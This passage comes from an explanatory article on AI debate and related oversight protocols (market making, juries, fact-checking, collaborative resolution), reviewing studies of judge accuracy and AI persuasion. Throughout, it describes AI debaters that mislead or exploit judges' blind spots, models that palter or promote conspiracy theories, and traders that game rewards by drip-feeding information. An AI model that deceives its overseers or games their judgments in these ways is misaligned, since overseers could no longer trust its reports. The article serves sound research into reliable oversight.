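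A judge that is becoming less accurate can still train a solver, as long as it approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on correct solutions are mistaken, but the solver still doubles its reward by being right. The accuracy of the verdicts and the quality of the trained system can therefore move in opposite directions. Here, the verdicts became less accurate, as the first view predicted, but the solutions did not. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants only the solutions, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the verdicts, for example to decide whether a system is safe.

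Kenton and colleagues think their task was more realistic because their solver still had much to learn, while the other solver could already solve most of its easier problems. They still expect debate training to produce a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

### Persuading people

No published experiment has trained debaters for this long against human judges. The best evidence on people comes from conversations with a single persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with that of people who had chatted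 about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

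Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a large number might itself make the case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular person. If the last explanation is right, a long message works like best-of-N, except that the listener picks out the best argument.

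This is a concern for a judge who hears one AI adviser, but less so for debates, where both sides usually have the same word limit and can both write quickly. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't help in training, however, because the verdict counts as soon as the judge gives it.

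### True and false claims from the same persuader

Most of those political positions had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether truth has an advantage. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

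| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Truth had no consistent advantage until the researchers asked for accuracy. In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people more towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them.

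The true side had one advantage that does not show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. As in pool A, the true side's best outcomes were better than the false side's, but this compares different people's reactions rather than arguments on the same question.

The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model didn't promote the theory it was assigned in about 15% of conversations, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other way. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Requiring accuracy therefore gave truth an advantage, but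 the selection of facts could still mislead people. The quotation software in Khan and colleagues' debates enforced a similar restriction and may have favoured the true side for the same reason.

### Why one persuader cannot predict a debate

A lone persuader's success depends on how far it can sway the listener, but the outcome of a debate depends on the difference in persuasiveness between the two sides. That difference can grow in favour of the truth even while each side becomes more dangerous when arguing without an opponent.

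Suppose the case for the true answer adds 1.2 to a judge's log-odds on that answer, and the case for the false answer subtracts 1. A judge who starts at 50% and hears only an AI adviser arguing for the false answer ends up 73% sure of it, while a judge who hears both sides in a debate ends up 55% sure of the true answer. If both sides become twice as persuasive, doubling these shifts, the first judge ends up 88% sure of the false answer and the debate judge 60% sure of the true one. If only the false side improves, the debate judge ends up just 31% sure of the true answer. Measuring how persuasive AI advisers are therefore cannot show whether a debate judge's confidence in the true answer will rise or fall.

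The two effects also can't simply be added together, because debaters can respond to each other. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A rebuttal can evidently undo much of the effect of misleading arguments. But nobody tells a debate judge which side has been misleading them, and the misleading side can reply. The study by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because the opponent never responded to the altered rhetoric.

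### Separating the two predictions

An experiment that improves only one debater will not show which view is right, because that side should win more often under both. The two pools from the start of the section illustrate this.

| Candidates for the true side | Candidates for the false side | True answer wins, pool A | True answer wins, pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 1 | 99.8% | 78% |
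| 1 | 16 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 99% | 2% |

Giving only the true side more candidates raises accuracy in both pools, and giving only the false side more lowers it. Accuracy moves in opposite directions in the two pools only when both sides improve together. The useful measurement is therefore the accuracy of human judges in debates between equally strong opponents, at several levels of strength. If accuracy rose with strength, that would support the view that an opponent makes selection harmless. If it fell, that would support the view that selection decides the verdict. If it stayed flat, as in the pixel experiment, that would mean the opponent cancels the extra pressure without helping the truth.

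Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both found that judges' accuracy rose as debaters got stronger, but their judges were AI models that couldn't read the story. An experiment with human judges should use trained debaters as well as best-of-N, keep transcript length fixed, and include questions without a text to quote from. It should also run consultancies at the same levels of debater strength, to check that the stronger debaters are more persuasive to people and not just to the AI model that selected their arguments. It should include the strongest debaters that can be trained, since accuracy could rise at first and fall later.

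This would take many judges. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% between two levels of strength needs about 290 independent verdicts at each level. Detecting a rise as small as the one Arnesen and colleagues found, such as from 73% to 77%, needs about 1,800 at each level.

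## Which safeguards make the verdict depend less on selection?

A verdict can depend on selection for several reasons. Chance may decide which arguments come up, an important argument may never appear, the judge may misjudge the arguments that do appear, or the debaters may care more about winning than about being right. Each problem needs a different safeguard, and researchers have tried few of them on human judges.

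| Fault | Safeguard | Trials with human judges of debates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Swapping the speaking order | In use, but with no separate measurement of its effect | A second judge |
| Chance | Several debates per question | None | Judges' time |
| Missing arguments | Market making | None | Needs people to draw the right conclusion unaided |
| Judge error | Juries | Votes of three people | More judges |
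| Judge error | Checklists | None | Slower verdicts |
| Judge error | Abstention | Reanalysis of one experiment | Many questions without a verdict |
| Judge error | Fact-checking | Automatic checks of quotations only | A reliable checker |
| Incentive to win | Collaboration between the AI systems | None | Loss of the opponent |

### Swapping the speaking order

The easiest safeguard is to show each exchange in both orders, using different judges for each, because nobody can judge the second order afresh after reading the first. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 study, with two versions of the debate on each of 100 questions.

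Judging each debate in both speaking orders removes the average advantage of a position, but it doesn't make judges better at identifying the true side. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Suppose order alone caused this gap, and two people judged every debate independently, one in each order. Both would be right 26% of the time, both would be wrong 22% of the time, and they would disagree on the other 52%. Keeping only the verdicts on which they agreed would discard about half of the questions, and only 54% of the remaining verdicts would be right. In training, though, averaging the two verdicts would stop a system from being rewarded for when it speaks.

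If the debaters reply to each other, the developer has to hold the debate twice so that each side opens once. Swapping the order is also necessary with more capable AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping positions changed 32% of a small Qwen3 model's verdicts on one benchmark, and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

### Several debates on one question

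A single debate shows the judge one selection from the argument pool. Holding several independent debates and taking the majority verdict averages over several selections. If each verdict is right with probability p, the majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 60%, this is 68%. The formula assumes that every question is equally difficult. Suppose instead that debates get the right verdict 75% of the time on 70% of the questions and 25% of the time on the other 30%, perhaps because the false answers to those questions have more appealing arguments. A single debate is still right 60% of the time on average.

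| Debates per question | Accuracy if all questions are equally hard | Accuracy if 30% of questions favour the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
| 21 | 83% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy cannot exceed 70%. On the questions that favour the false answer, each extra debate makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. Repeating the debate reduces errors caused by an unlucky selection of arguments, but not errors caused by a weakness that all the debates share.

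A developer can detect such a mixture without knowing the right answers. Five verdicts on the same question should be unanimous about 9% of the time if all questions are equally hard, but 24% of the time with the mixture. This doesn't reveal which questions are misleading, because judges agree just as often on a question they get right 75% of the time as on one they get wrong 75% of the time. Unanimous verdicts would also be less reliable with the mixture, at 70% correct compared with 88% if all questions were equally hard.

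Repeating a debate makes the verdict depend less on selection only if the new debates present different arguments. Sampling an AI judge several times on one transcript, as Kenton and colleagues did in their training runs, averages out the judge's randomness but leaves the selection of arguments unchanged. Even new debates may repeat the old selection if the debaters have learned which arguments work best, so repetition probably helps least with the strongest debaters. A developer could increase variety by rewording the question or, in a recursive debate, by starting from a different sub-claim. Five debates take five times as much human reading, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to save people's time.

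### Market making

Repeating a debate doesn't help if no debater ever makes the decisive argument. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method that pays an AI model to find it. The method, described in *AI safety via market making* (2020), resembles a prediction market, in which the price of a bet reflects how likely an event is. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. A model called the predictor estimates how probable a human will consider "yes" at the end of the procedure.
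2. A second model, the trader, sees this estimate and writes an argument meant to move it as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor revises its estimate. The trader's reward is the size of the change.
4. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The closer each of the predictor's estimates was to it, the better the predictor scores.

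After training, the developers discard the trader and use the predictor. Ideally, it immediately gives the belief that a person would hold after hearing every relevant argument.

A stable estimate would be informative because people can profit from arguments that move it. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs 40 cents, and someone with $10 knows an argument that will raise the probability to 60%. They can buy 25 shares, make the argument and own shares worth $15. If they know an argument that will lower the probability to 20%, they can buy "no" shares at 60 cents and end up with $13.33. If the price has stopped moving, nobody has an argument left that they could profit from.

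A debater has to defend one answer, while the trader can argue for whichever side the predictor has underrated. On questions with many possible answers, the trader can raise any of them, not just the two that a pair of debaters would defend. But the trader must care only about the next change in the estimate, because if it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each.

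### Objections to market making

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that market making could compete with debate. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they have read. Shah's example is adding up a long list when each argument can cover only two numbers. With 1,024 numbers, debaters need to halve the list only ten times, as with the row of switches, but a trader would have to take the human through all 1,023 additions. In complexity theory, debate corresponds to PSPACE and market making only to the smaller class NP.

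Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. For example, the trader could point out that the predictor gives one total for the first half of the list and another for the second, and the human would only have to add the two. The trader would profit from exposing any mistake on a short list, so the predictor would learn to get short lists right, then longer ones.

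Shah objected that this makes people rely on answers they cannot check. The trader might support "8 − 5 = 2" with the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then support that with the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Sums can always be broken into smaller sums, which rules out such circular arguments, but most questions have no obvious simpler cases. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

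A belief can also be stable and false. Hubinger accepts that some bad arguments may convince people more than any good argument, even after they have heard every reply. One commenter described a simpler case, in which the trader's first argument persuades the human not to read the others. No later argument can then change the belief, and the predictor is rewarded for predicting it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) spells out the assumption that would rule out such failures: every bad argument, and every bad rebuttal, has an explanation of what is wrong with it.

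Other beliefs may take too long to settle. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since and still disagree. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would report whatever the person thought at that point, which would again depend on which arguments came up first. Hubinger would stop only when the estimate had settled, but he could not say how the predictor would behave on questions that take longer to settle than any it was trained on.

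*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version without people. The same AI model played both roles, and the predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a human's. The study measured how much the predictor improved from its first answer to its last. On a test of common misconceptions, the average gain was 6 percentage points for the Qwen models, 5 for Llama and 3 for GPT. On four other tests, the Qwen models gained 6 to 10 points on average, while the other two families gained less than two points or lost about one.

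Some of this gain may come from letting the model reconsider its answer, since the comparison did not include a model that did so without a trader. The stopping rule was also loose. Gho and colleagues treated the estimate as settled when the last three figures were within 0.2 of each other, so 45%, 55% and 65% would count even though they cross from "no" to "yes". They also assumed that both roles acted in good faith, so they did not test whether a trader would mislead the predictor for a reward.

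### Juries

The remaining problems come from the judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards them. He proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), and Carro and colleagues tested some of that paper's suggestions.

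A jury makes it harder for a dishonest debater to steer the debate, because the debater has to find a claim that fools most of the jurors. Suppose each juror misjudges 10% of claims, each has different blind spots, and the debater knows all of those blind spots and can lead the debate to any of 20 claims.

| Jurors | Claims on which the majority is wrong | Chance that at least one of the 20 claims fools the majority |
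|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5% |

If all the jurors misjudge the same 10% of claims, the chance stays at 88% no matter how many jurors there are. If most jurors lean towards the wrong answer, voting makes a wrong verdict more likely.

Everything therefore depends on how far the jurors' errors coincide. If the correlation between any two jurors' errors is ρ, then n jurors are worth about

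n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, seven jurors are worth 2.5, and a thousand are worth 3.3. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post that applies this formula to prover-estimator debate, points out that checking jurors one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would have the expected error rate, and the correlation would show only when someone compared their errors on the same claims.

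AI juries do badly by this measure. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of the same Qwen3 judge and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of a MiniMax judge. However many copies are used, the Qwen3 jury is worth barely more than one independent judge, and the MiniMax jury about one and a half. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt. *SLMJury* (2026) compared all ten possible three-member juries from a pool of five AI judges, and the best was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three general-purpose language models was the same wrong answer.

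Diversity helped when AI judges discussed the debate with each other. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that mixed models and personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. The improvement in the mixed panels could have come from varying either the models or the personas. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

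The evidence from people is more encouraging. In the same study, majority voting in groups of three helped about as much as it would have if the jurors' errors had been independent. However, the debaters defended assigned statements and were not searching for mistakes that most people share. If a trained debater had chosen the claims, the same jurors' errors might coincide much more.

UK AISI lists how to reduce systematic human error among its open research problems. Geoffrey Irving's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting one debater overrule a limited share of human answers, to address errors that a whole jury would make.

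### Checklists and abstention

Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a side. They draw on research in which checklists and structured criteria have made different courtroom judges' decisions more alike. Nobody has tested this on debates. The closest evidence is that people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right more often, but telling others to look for such evidence may not have the same effect.

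Greater consistency is useful when judges differ because of carelessness or mood. But in a jury, voting already removes much of the error that varies from juror to juror, and a checklist that omits something important might lead every juror to overlook it. Debaters trained against a fixed checklist would also learn to satisfy it.

Abstention means giving no verdict when the judge is too unsure. Carro and colleagues tested this on human verdicts they had already collected, by dropping those below a chosen level of confidence. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but just 27.6% of the verdicts met that threshold. More than half of the discarded verdicts, about 56%, were correct.

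Relying on judges' confidence is risky because persuasive arguments raise it. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, people became more confident but no more accurate. Letting judges abstain also creates a bad incentive in training if an abstention counts as a draw, because a debater with a hopeless case then gains by confusing the judge.

Disagreement between debates on the same question may be a better reason to abstain, since it shows directly that the verdict depends on the selection. A developer could refuse to use any verdict that changes when it swaps the order or repeats the debate. This rule would still let through errors that every debate produces, and debaters could learn to force a disagreement when they expect to lose.

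### Checking a few facts

A judge who can check some of the debaters' claims doesn't always do better than one who can't, as an experiment with AI judges shows. Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. Only the debaters had the full descriptions of the continents. The judge was either another copy of the model or a much smaller model, and it could ask a separate AI model whether the descriptions supported particular statements.

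| Statements the judge could check | Dishonest debater's wins, large judge | Dishonest debater's wins, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one to five checks than with none. The large judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318.

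When checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the large judge had usually received a misleading answer from the checker. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. The small judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on the main question.

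When only some claims can be checked, someone has to choose which ones, so checking is another form of selection. A confirmed claim should affect the verdict only if it would be less likely to be true under the other answer, and judges may forget this once they see it marked as correct. Khan and colleagues used software that automatically checked every quotation in their debates, for both human and AI judges, so nobody had to choose which to check. But the software could verify only that the words were in the story, not that they supported the conclusion. Similarly, debaters instructed to be accurate can still mislead with true facts.

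### Collaboration between the AI systems

All of these safeguards leave the debaters with a reason to mislead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove that reason in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They ask the two AI systems to settle their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions, a method that borrows from human mediation.

1. Two AI consultants answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. The procedure continues only if they disagree.
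2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each updates its confidence, decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which one consultant had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges in the main comparison were two weak AI models.

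| What the AI judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Each consultant's case, written separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

The judge had little influence on the last figure. The consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues report. The method makes the judge's verdict less sensitive to the arguments shown, but mainly by letting the consultants decide. A judge who always sided with the more accurate consultant of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, although a judge may not know which consultant that is.

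When consultants agree on the wrong answer, the judge gets no warning. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer 57% of the time when they wrote separately and 38% when they tried to agree. With stronger AI judges, the advantage over debate reversed, and debate did about three points better.

The method also assumes that both consultants are honest. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would make debate and collaboration similarly vulnerable, but debate at least gives the other side a reason to expose the dishonesty. Two copies of one model might also make the same mistake or omit the same fact, leaving no disagreement to resolve. One compromise is a critic that can either agree with a solution or object to it, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The critic helped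 some AI judges, but researchers have not yet tested it with human judges.
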